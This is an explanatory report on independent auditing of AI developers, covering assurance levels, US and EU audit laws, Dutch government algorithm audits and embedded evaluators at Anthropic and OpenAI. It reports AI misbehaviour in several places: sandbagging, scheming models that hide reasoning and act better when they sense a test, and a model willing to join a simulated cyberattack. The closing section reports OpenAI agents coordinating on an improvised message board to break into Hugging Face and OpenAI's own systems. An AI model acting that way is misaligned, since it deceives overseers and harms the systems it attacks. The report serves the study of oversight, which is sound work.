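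At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests to see whether it has published only the favourable results. The auditor also checks for sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability in tests, and compares statistical signatures to confirm that customers are using the model that was tested. The auditor then uses decision records and interviews to check whether managers followed the company's own rule for releasing a model. These checks can detect negligence but could miss a second model outside the sample.

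At AAL-3, auditors have white-box access to every model and can examine any decision. They add up the company's use of computing power, so a large undisclosed training run would leave a gap in the accounts. Someone other than the auditee must pay them. Even so, Brundage and colleagues say a very sceptical party would not rely on the result when the stakes were very high, because a determined company might have compromised the monitoring.

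AAL-4 borrows from arms-control treaty verification. Several independently selected teams make unannounced inspections and take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and whistleblowers can earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as checking whether the United States and China were both keeping to an AI safety agreement.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. This seriously limits the proposal, because distrust of companies that check their own work is one of the main reasons for hiring auditors. AAL-1 and AAL-2, the two levels within reach, both assume that the company is not trying to deceive its auditors, so they are better at finding mistakes than fraud.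 Brundage and colleagues also acknowledge that AAL-1 would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields, so a company that advertises an "audited" model may have had only a few weeks' scrutiny.

Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI systems, and would gain from a larger market. Contributors did not have to endorse every claim.

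### What current rules ask of auditors

Governments and standards bodies have started to regulate auditors, with very different degrees of force.

In Europe, Article 37 of the Digital Services Act makes the audits compulsory. A platform that receives anything other than a positive opinion must respond to the auditor's recommendations within a month and justify any that it rejects. The international standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is for bodies that certify "AI management systems", meaning an organisation's policies and procedures for handling AI. Such a certificate does not show that a particular model is safe.

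The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the most detailed American rule for frontier developers. California and New York had already passed safety laws for large developers, but only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

California has since passed two laws about AI auditors, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on the same day, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 creates "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems, and passed the Assembly by 67 votes to 6 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*). The office of its sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors.

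Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Reuters reported the deadline for hiring them in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

| Rule | Who faces an audit, and when | What it asks of the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 37 | Very large online platforms and search engines, at least once a year | Expertise in risk management and technical competence; no related non-audit work for the platform in the 12 months before or after; no more than ten consecutive years as its auditor; no fee that depends on the result |
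| ISO/IEC 42006 | Organisations that seek a certificate for their AI management system; voluntary | Compliance with the general rules for certification bodies, plus competence in AI |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train the largest models; yearly from 2028 | Demonstrated competence, including access to experts in frontier-model safety; no financial interest in the developer, or the developer in the auditor; no payment that depends on the result |
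| California SB 813 | Companies that choose an assessment; from 1 January 2027 | Appropriate expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies assessed |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody in particular, since it concerns auditors | Standards of independence, transparency and integrity for auditors on the state registry |
| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which are to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 | Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 |

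The audit required by the Illinois law resembles an assurance engagement in many ways. The auditor may see unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary, though the developer can insist on review at its own offices and restrict note-taking. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviation and assess the developer's internal controls. The report must also name the people involved, disclose their conflicts of interest and describe the method. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

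The statute limits the required audit to compliance with Section 10, though Levi and colleagues describe it more broadly as an audit of compliance with the act's obligations. Section 10 requires each developer to publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, and avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor would therefore seem to have grounds to check what the company has told the public. The audit does not cover the duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours, which is in another section.

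Penalties are modest for companies of this size. Levi and colleagues give a maximum of $1 million for a first violation, including failure to have the audit done, and $3 million for each later one. The first fine would be no more than Brundage and colleagues' rough estimate of the cost of an AAL-2 audit.

California comes closest to licensing auditors, but its legislators considered a stronger version. An earlier draft of SB 813 would have had a state commission write minimum and advanced standards, as well as procedures for suspending auditors, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The signed law gives the work to the existing Government Operations Agency, which will convene working groups to help identify safety standards.

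### Too few standards and too few auditors

Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a term financial auditors understand. According to BABL's staff, AI auditors had little or no agreed practice to follow in 2024 and trained largely on the job.

For a field scan presented in 2022, Costanza-Chock and colleagues catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations engaged in algorithm auditing or closely related work, surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten leading practitioners. They called for compulsory independent audits against clear standards, publication of the main findings, and formal evaluation of auditors, possibly with accreditation. At the time, confidentiality agreements with clients often prevented auditors from publishing their results.

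*Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, found that the supply of capable evaluators still lagged behind the technology. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc.

More training would not solve the whole problem, because auditors also need something valid to measure. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors intend, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. The comparison with accounting is weakest here, because accountants can check every company's balance sheet against the same rules. Illinois, by contrast, lets each developer define its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so a company could pass an audit by faithfully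 following a poor framework.

*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, an essay on New York's safety law, similarly criticises audits that only check compliance. It proposes that auditors also repeat the developer's capability tests, attack its safeguards, and judge whether the framework is adequate for the risks. The ban on misleading statements might give an Illinois auditor a reason to repeat some tests, but the audit duty does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is adequate.

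Supporters of the profession reply that standards and auditors will develop together. Brundage and colleagues recommend a tiered accreditation programme with specialist endorsements, and would let a lead auditor subcontract work that needs other skills. The European think tank interface wants governments to stimulate supply through grants and competitions. Others are producing the kind of practical tools that accountants already have. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers a table of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, interview questions for each of them, a scale for rating how mature the company's processes are, and a report template.

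Another argument for starting before the standards are complete comes from drug regulation. The United States made approval of new drugs compulsory only after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937, and Brundage and colleagues do not want AI auditing to wait for a comparable disaster. But starting early is also risky, because if a weak audit becomes the accepted standard, companies will have little reason to pay for a stronger one. The White House timetable already creates this risk, since the six companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due.

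### When an audit becomes a formality

In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen (2025) argues that vague terms allow "checkbox compliance", which looks rigorous while ignoring real risks. Excessive precision can have the same effect. BABL's staff warn that if a law's requirements are too restrictive, auditors may work through a list without achieving its purpose. They criticise Local Law 144 for focusing on how to disclose impact ratios.

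The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites the same law as an example of one whose scope is too narrow to change much. It also warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. A company can point to a favourable report after something goes wrong, even if the auditor never examined the part that failed.

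Competition between auditors can make this worse. BABL's staff found little to stop an audit firm from making its audits easy to pass to win clients. Companies can then look for a lenient auditor, a practice known in finance as opinion shopping. An audit firm that adopts stricter independence rules than the law requires is at a disadvantage. BABL has a commercial interest in the subject, but it is describing a weakness in its own industry.

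Professional standards do not remove the problem if the profession writes them loosely. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that assess AI, has published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that AEF-1's employment check misses people who recently worked for the company they are evaluating or have a job offer from it.

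Older professions have had similar failures. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors had given no warning, and the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which followed too much reliance on the manufacturer's own certification. They also describe an "expectations gap" in finance, where the public believes an audit rules out fraud but auditors promise much less.

Supporters of licensing would let auditors choose their own tests and change the scope when they find something unexpected, so that a company could not prepare for a fixed list. If a company refused access without good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can. Every report would state its assurance level, which would help to narrow the expectations gap.

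Audit cards, the standard disclosures about who carried out an audit and how, are meant to help outsiders recognise a superficial audit. A reader who learns that the auditor had two weeks, black-box access and a consulting contract with the developer can give the result less weight. The Illinois law already requires several of the same disclosures, including conflicts of interest, methods and the nature of the information reviewed. But audit cards depend on the auditor's honesty, and they do not improve a poor test.

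Somebody therefore has to check the auditors, and perhaps also the people who check them. BABL's staff call this a "regress of mistrust", a phrase they borrow from the accounting scholar Michael Power. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors under the White House Accord, and calls the gap a giant loophole. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit from a rule that favoured accredited firms.

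Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body to oversee algorithm auditors, like the one that oversees American financial auditors. The body would write standards for the government to approve, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would also fund evaluators, because companies currently select the outside firms that assess them.

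## The case for auditors appointed by a public body

Accreditation can keep incompetent audit firms out of the market, but a company can still choose the most agreeable accredited firm and decide which files to show it. Some reformers would have a public body make both decisions. Raji and colleagues argue that a third-party audit may be no different in practice from an internal one if the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the audit's scope and the auditor's access, and has to do little afterwards.

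One of their examples is ORCAA's audit of the screening company HireVue, which covered only one of its candidate assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. HireVue also made people sign a nondisclosure agreement before they could read the report. Raji and colleagues criticised the draft of the Digital Services Act on similar grounds, because it let platforms choose and pay their "independent" auditors.

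### Lessons from Enron, hospitals and nursing homes

The proposed alternative combines incident reports, an oversight board and access to data on terms that the auditee does not set. Each part responds to problems in other industries.

A regulator with few inspectors has to decide where to send them. Raji and colleagues propose a national system through which outsiders could report harm from an algorithm. If reports about one product accumulated, the regulator could make it a priority and offer contracts or bounties to outside auditors. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already collects reports about drugs and medical devices to catch problems that appear only after a product is on sale. In nursing homes, complaints have predicted how well a home would do at later inspections. But residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to complain about the state of their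 streets, so a regulator that simply counted complaints would neglect these residents. People may also not know that an algorithm was used to judge them, so Raji and colleagues want organisations to disclose the algorithms they use.

Congress created the oversight board for auditors of public companies in 2002, in response to the Enron scandal. Enron had overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also sold it consulting services and feared losing a lucrative client. Studies have since found that auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it could not, and that its inspections drove some weaker auditors out of the market.

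A board for algorithm auditors would accredit them, discipline those who broke the rules, and decide whether they could sell other services to auditees. It would also set the scope and standards of audits. Without clear standards and training, even honest inspectors reach different conclusions. In one study, food-safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. Raji and colleagues therefore want auditors to ask narrow questions, such as whether an advertising platform violates a particular provision of the Fair Housing Act, rather than simply whether it is biased.

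Much of this resembles the body that Brundage and colleagues propose for a licensed profession. Raji and colleagues go further and recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay the fees. One of their reasons is an experiment in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool.

The last part, access, addresses a different weakness, which is that auditors may see a distorted picture. A study of audits by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers found that they missed major violations, partly because managers screened the information and interviews beforehand. Advance warning can also distort what an inspector sees. At 205 English hospitals, patients reported cleaner conditions during periods when inspections took place. Algorithm auditors could guard against this by querying the live system without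 notice.

Companies object that access would expose their secrets. Raji and colleagues reply that the auditor does not need a copy of the model. The US standards agency, NIST, tests face-recognition software through an interface that lets companies run their models without handing them over. An oversight board could vet the auditors who used such an interface and limit them to what the audit required.

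Each of the studies behind this design tested one part of it, mostly in industries that have little to do with software. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that the parts may depend on one another, since access may be useful only to an independent auditor.

### The Dutch audits of government algorithms

Some public bodies already audit algorithms themselves. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks how the Dutch government spends money and runs its services, first wrote its own criteria because the government had no set of basic requirements. The framework, introduced in the Court's *Understanding algorithms* (2021), covers governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, ethics and IT general controls (basic safeguards, such as rules about who can log in to a system). The Court consulted many government organisations about the framework, so future auditees had some influence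 on the criteria.

For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit, rather than the audited organisations, chose which algorithms to examine. It selected one from each of nine organisations, looking for large effects on people or businesses and a high risk of careless use, and included both simple and complex systems. Three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements.

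| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Central Office for Motor Vehicle Driver Testing | Decides whether someone is medically fit to drive | Met all requirements |
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matches traffic fines to number plates | Met all requirements |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checks benefit payments | Met all requirements |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Helps decide which businesses receive COVID-19 support | Inadequate IT general controls |
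| Benefits department of the tax administration | Helps award housing benefits | Inadequate IT general controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Inadequate IT general controls |
| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | Several failures, including no check for bias |
| Directorate-General for Migration | Checks whether a foreign national is already registered | Several failures, including no agreement with the supplier on who was responsible for what |
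| National Office for Identity Data | Assesses the quality of passport photographs | Several failures, including no independent way to verify that the algorithm worked |

Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Test applications sent from outside could not have revealed this.

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that the minister for digitisation took immediate action in response, but it calls the reaction of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying". The Court could only ask the responsible minister to press them.

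Later work suggests that nine algorithms were a small part of the total. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) covers 433 AI systems that 70 government organisations said they were using or had used. Only 5% of these were in the public Algorithm Register, and for more than half, the organisations had not weighed the risks against the benefits. The Court also concluded that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk, because EU law will impose extra conditions on high-risk ones. This incentive supports the argument for letting someone outside the organisation choose what to audit.

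In May 2026 the Court published the results of a more recent audit, of a police system called iTrechter, which uses profiles and data from sensors such as number-plate cameras. The Court's answers to parliament's questions appear in the Vaste commissie voor Digitale Zaken's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). The police had objective grounds for the characteristics in the profiles that the Court examined, which reduces the risk of direct discrimination. But they had taken no measures against indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral criterion puts one group at a disadvantage. They had not assessed the system's effect on data protection or, for about half the profiles, explicitly justified the need for the personal data. Some of the software was so old that they could not always show that standard security measures were in place, and they plan to replace it.

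The result shows a gap in the police's checks for discrimination similar to the one the Court found four years earlier. The Court had audited a different police algorithm in 2022, so the result does not show that the police ignored its earlier advice.

The same round of audits covered the algorithm that customs officers use to check strategic goods passing through the Netherlands. In *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Financiën en Nationale Schuld (IX)* (2026), the Court (Algemene Rekenkamer) calls for improvements to this algorithm. Inspectors from the justice ministry have also examined algorithms that assess whether prisoners are likely to reoffend, according to Dutch News' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026).

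Other countries are at an earlier stage. For the *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) by EUROSAI, the European association of national audit offices, twelve offices examined how well prepared their governments were for AI. EUROSAI says auditors will need new skills, methods and tools to assess AI systems.

### Powers over private developers

National audit offices mostly examine public bodies, so the Dutch results provide little evidence of how well a public auditor could audit a large AI company. In Europe, that task is the responsibility of the European Commission, which has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

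Article 92 of the act lets the Commission evaluate a model when information from the provider is not enough to judge compliance. It can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint experts who are independent of AI providers, and may request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. This comes close to what Raji and colleagues recommend, since a public body chooses the auditor and requests access. The Next Web, in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026), reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But Article 92 does not require regular evaluations, so a provider may never face one.

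*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that members of the US Congress have put forward to create a regulator for advanced AI in the Commerce Department. All three would set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ on who would do the testing.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main government powers | Status on 4 December 2026 |
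|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block a release, and limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approve or refuse each advanced model before its release | Proposed by Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards | Proposed by Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat |

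Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act departs furthest from the present system, in which companies mostly choose their own evaluators. Government staff would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. Testing before internal use matters because a company may use its most capable model for its own research long before customers see it. If developers selected and paid the verification organisations under the other two bills, those organisations would be more like members of a licensed profession than public appointees.

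None of the bills is law, and any that Congress has not passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will lapse. The FRONTIER Act has also lost some formal support. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, proposed the original bill in July, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

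### Expertise, delay, politics and capture

Governments may not have enough people who can do this work. Raji and colleagues concede that AI oversight needs far more scale, expertise and agility than government agencies can currently supply, and they consider a fully public inspection system unlikely in the near term. A 2022 bill would have given the US Federal Trade Commission 75 new positions to narrow the gap. Demand for audits has grown since then. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, while lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do.

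A public body can reduce the problem by appointing outsiders instead of hiring them. Raji and colleagues would accredit law firms, journalists and public-interest groups as well as academics. They prefer accreditation to state licensing because licensing tends to reduce the supply of services, and studies of accountants and dentists found that it had little effect on quality. Accrediting these groups would widen the pool of auditors for many audits, but it would help less with frontier models, where the regulator would compete with developers for a small number of specialists.

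Public procedures can also be slow. The Dutch auditors published their framework in January 2021 and their first full set of results almost 16 months later, in May 2022. That delay may be acceptable for software that matches fines to number plates, but an AI company may have replaced its model several times by then. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it became law, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. However, the power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost immediately. Evaluators already working inside a company could also start testing a new model without first negotiating access.

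Political pressure is harder to prevent by design, because the powers that make a regulator effective also make it worth influencing. The Dutch Court is independent of the ministers it audits and avoids some disputes by declining to advise on questions it considers political, but it cannot order anyone to switch off an algorithm. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary, a member of the president's cabinet, could block a model's release. A president could press the secretary to favour one company or punish another. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises due process and reserves the emergency powers for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", but someone still has to decide what counts as serious. Raji and colleagues leave open the option of an oversight board outside any government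 agency, which would put more distance between the auditors and elected politicians.

A regulator can also come to serve the industry it supervises, a problem known as regulatory capture. Evaluators who work inside a company may be especially vulnerable, since they depend on its staff for explanations and see them every day. Research on food-safety inspections suggests that frequent contact can improve inspectors' expertise but also expose them to social pressure and bribery. Rotating evaluators could reduce this risk, but the evidence for rotation in financial auditing is mixed, and replacing evaluators would lose knowledge that takes months to acquire.

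Capture can be hard to recognise from outside. The FDA has largely relied on companies' own benchmarks when assessing medical devices that use AI. Raji and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, but a captured agency might behave the same way.

Companies can also try to shape the rules before a regulator exists. In October 2026 *Politico* published a leaked draft of a federal AI bill. Anthropic, which the bill would regulate, had been circulating the text to lawmakers as its own proposal. One journalist, Hashim (2026), argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

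One protection is to ensure that the public body is not the only auditor. NIST had the access and expertise to measure how face-recognition software performed across demographic groups, but for years its regular tests did not do so. It began in 2019, after outside researchers had shown the need for such tests in an audit called *Gender Shades*. NIST then found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white people.

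Having several regulators offers similar protection. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws, so a state could still demand a stricter audit if the federal regulator became too close to the companies. The original FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would have set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules.

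## The case for auditing from inside the company

A regulator can order an AI company to hand over documents, but it has to know what to ask for. Some auditors argue that the most important evidence lies in how a company trains its systems, how staff use them before release, and what people do when something goes wrong. These practices change from week to week, and staff don't write all of them down. On this view, someone has to follow the work from inside, as an employee or an embedded evaluator (an outside assessor with access close to an employee's).

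### Internal audit teams and SMACTR

The best-known method for internal audits comes from *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) by Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google. They observed that outsiders usually examine a system after its release, when it may already have hurt people and its faults are hard to trace. An internal team can start while the system is still a proposal.

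The paper follows an imaginary consultancy with two possible contracts. One is for a tool that screens reports of child abuse, and the other is for a photo booth that takes a picture when someone smiles. The method, SMACTR, takes its name from its five stages:

1. Scoping: the auditors review what the system is for and whom it might harm, and confirm which of the company's principles apply. They look at similar products but hardly touch the system itself.
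2. Mapping: they work out who is building the system and who has a stake in it, interview staff about how decisions are made, and start ranking the possible failures.
3. Artifact collection: they gather the records that development should have produced, such as descriptions of the training data and of the model's intended uses. A checklist shows which are missing.
4. Testing: they try to make the system fail, compare its performance across groups of people, and estimate how likely and how serious each failure is.
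5. Reflection: they compare the results with the principles from the first stage. With the engineers, they write a plan to reduce the risks, and the company decides whether to go ahead.

The ranking uses failure modes and effects analysis, a technique from safety engineering. In a common version, staff score each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores. Suppose the photo booth often misses older people's smiles, and staff score this 3, 6 and 2, which gives 36. If the screening tool wrongly marks poor families as dangerous, the scores might be 9, 5 and 8, which gives 360. The auditors would test for the second failure first. The scores are judgements, so a team under pressure to launch could lower them.

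SMACTR produces documents that a later investigator can use, but its auditors judge a product against principles that the company chose. Raji, Smart and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, credits internal teams with deep knowledge of their systems, and outside assessors with independent methods and specialised expertise. Embedded evaluation is an attempt to combine these strengths in the same people.

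### Why outsiders would move in

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest argument for embedding auditors in the company. Most outside evaluators test a model through a programming interface before its release. They cannot see how the developer uses AI agents in its own research, what those agents have permission to do, or who responds when a monitoring system raises an alarm. Remote evaluators given a replica of the company's systems would struggle to confirm that it matched the original, which changes all the time.

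An evaluator working on site can compare a policy document with what staff say and what the software does, and can ask about any discrepancy the same day. Working on site can also be more secure, because the company does not have to send sensitive material or login details over the internet.

In March 2026 the nonprofit METR tried auditing from inside the company at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. One evaluator spent three weeks examining part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several weaknesses that the company had not known about. Anthropic fixed one of them in less than 24 hours. The pilot shows that a visiting evaluator can find faults that staff have missed, but it did not test what a remote evaluator could find in the same time.

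Other industries have long used resident inspectors. The US nuclear regulator keeps at least two at every power plant, and American slaughterhouses cannot operate without a federal inspector present. But those inspectors have legal powers, while embedded evaluators in AI depend on an agreement with the developer.

Charnock and colleagues therefore set out seven questions that the two sides should settle before work begins.

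| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal AI agents; the agents' permissions and security controls; whether models behave as their developers intend | All three, as a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Direct use of internal systems; contact with staff; documents | All three, with the same access as staff who do similar work |
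| How long do they stay? | A fixed period; until they meet agreed goals; continuously | Continuously |
| When do assessments happen? | When the developer chooses; on a schedule; after certain events; unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all four in advance, and require a reason for any refusal of access |
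| What do they publish? | Nothing; a statement that the assessment took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months, with narrow limits on redaction |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular; a senior safety employee; the board or a similar body; a government agency | The safety employee first, then the board; a government agency as the system matures |

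It will be hard to persuade developers to accept some of these recommendations, because evaluators may overhear secrets unrelated to their work and a competitor could later hire them. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before evaluators can take such a job. Some American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised.

Legal risk is harder to remove. An evaluator's notes could become evidence in a lawsuit. A US court, for example, made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. As long as embedding is voluntary, a careful company that invites evaluators in takes on this risk, while a careless one can avoid it by refusing. An exit clause that lets developers stop publication could reassure them, but they would be most likely to use it when the findings were bad. Charnock and colleagues ultimately want guarantees that developers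 cannot block publication.

### What the finished model may not reveal

Embedded evaluators could also watch a model during training. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argues for this in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026). Apollo is mainly concerned about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend and deliberately hides its intentions or abilities.

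Tests of the finished model fail to catch a scheming system only if it misbehaves only where its developers can't see and its reasoning is too unclear to show how it would act in other situations. Partway through training, such a model might still reason openly about how to score well with the software that grades it, and only later learn to leave such thoughts out. An auditor who tested only the final version would miss that earlier reasoning.

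Apollo Research (2026) gives another reason for deeper access. Some models can detect when they are being tested and may behave better during the test than afterwards, so a good test result is weak evidence that such a model is safe.

Apollo proposes three kinds of assessment:

- *Checkpoint tests* use versions of the model that the developer saved during training. The developer can run the tests itself and return the results, or let evaluators query the saved versions directly.
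- *Data inspections* cover the examples, tasks and rewards used in training. They can show whether one faulty dataset taught the model to scheme, which is fairly easy to fix, or whether hundreds of tasks each encouraged it slightly.
- *Process reviews* cover the developer's decisions during training. Suppose staff notice alarming reasoning and respond by training the model on examples of more acceptable reasoning. Doing so once may be sensible. After many repetitions, they may have taught the model to hide what it is thinking.

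The evidence for this argument is incomplete. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 model in which explicit remarks about being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one phase of training. This shows that such behaviour can change greatly in training, but not that it can vanish before release. They also describe a model called Hacker-Opus, which Anthropic's standard automated tests did not identify as severely misaligned even though it was very willing to join a simulated cyberattack. A better behavioural test found the problem without anyone having to inspect the training data.

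Apollo Research says it is very uncertain whether scheming is much easier to detect during training, and that nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge outside experiments. It also plans to carry out these assessments, so it would benefit from demand for them. It makes a stronger practical case that evaluators can work while training continues, so they need not delay a release, and that a developer worried about revealing secrets could start with an old training run.

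### The agreements of 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026). They would have desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. The company could redact material that was commercially sensitive, legally privileged, confidential to a third party or a security risk, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

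Six days later Anthropic announced its first partner, the consultancy Accenture, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic will pay Accenture, though it says pooled or government funding would be better.

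Anthropic next started to give a METR team employee-like access, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026). The update also says that evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. METR takes no payment for its assessments, so it can meet that condition more easily than Accenture can.

METR had already been working at Anthropic on a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the staffing and dates. The table compares these arrangements with the March pilot and METR's work at OpenAI in the summer.

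| Arrangement | Access | Duration | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | One evaluator, limited to part of the agent-monitoring system | Three weeks | METR published its findings, with sensitive information redacted |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August | Three researchers, with agents' records and staff interviews | Six days | METR published a report; OpenAI could redact almost any non-public information |
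| METR at Anthropic, August–October | The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, with internal data and about 15 interviews | Just over 11 weeks | METR published a report; Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could say that it had |
| Accenture at Anthropic, announced in September | Comparable to an employee's | Investment planned over five years | Anthropic said there were no standards yet for how embedded evaluators should report |
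| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Six staff with employee-like access, company equipment and workspace | Ongoing, under Amodei's commitment | METR publishes its conclusions without a company veto; Anthropic can require some redactions |

The details of the October arrangement come from Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, and from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

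After Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access. In November OpenAI reached agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a research lab) and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation shows how much the terms of access can affect a result. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them communicated on a message board they improvised, and about 700 joined the attack.

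METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days at OpenAI. The company invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in all. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

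Both sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they meant for release?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to hide their actions?
6. How did they work together?
7. Did the design of the test contribute?

OpenAI proposed the last question and set the dates that the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. Those dates excluded the unauthorised message boards that agents had used in training since May, and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also ruled out any judgement on OpenAI's safeguards, its planned repairs, or how training had produced the behaviour. The researchers could therefore explain what the agents did, but not judge whether OpenAI should have prevented it. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier said that a full investigation should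 look for causes in training and could take weeks or months.

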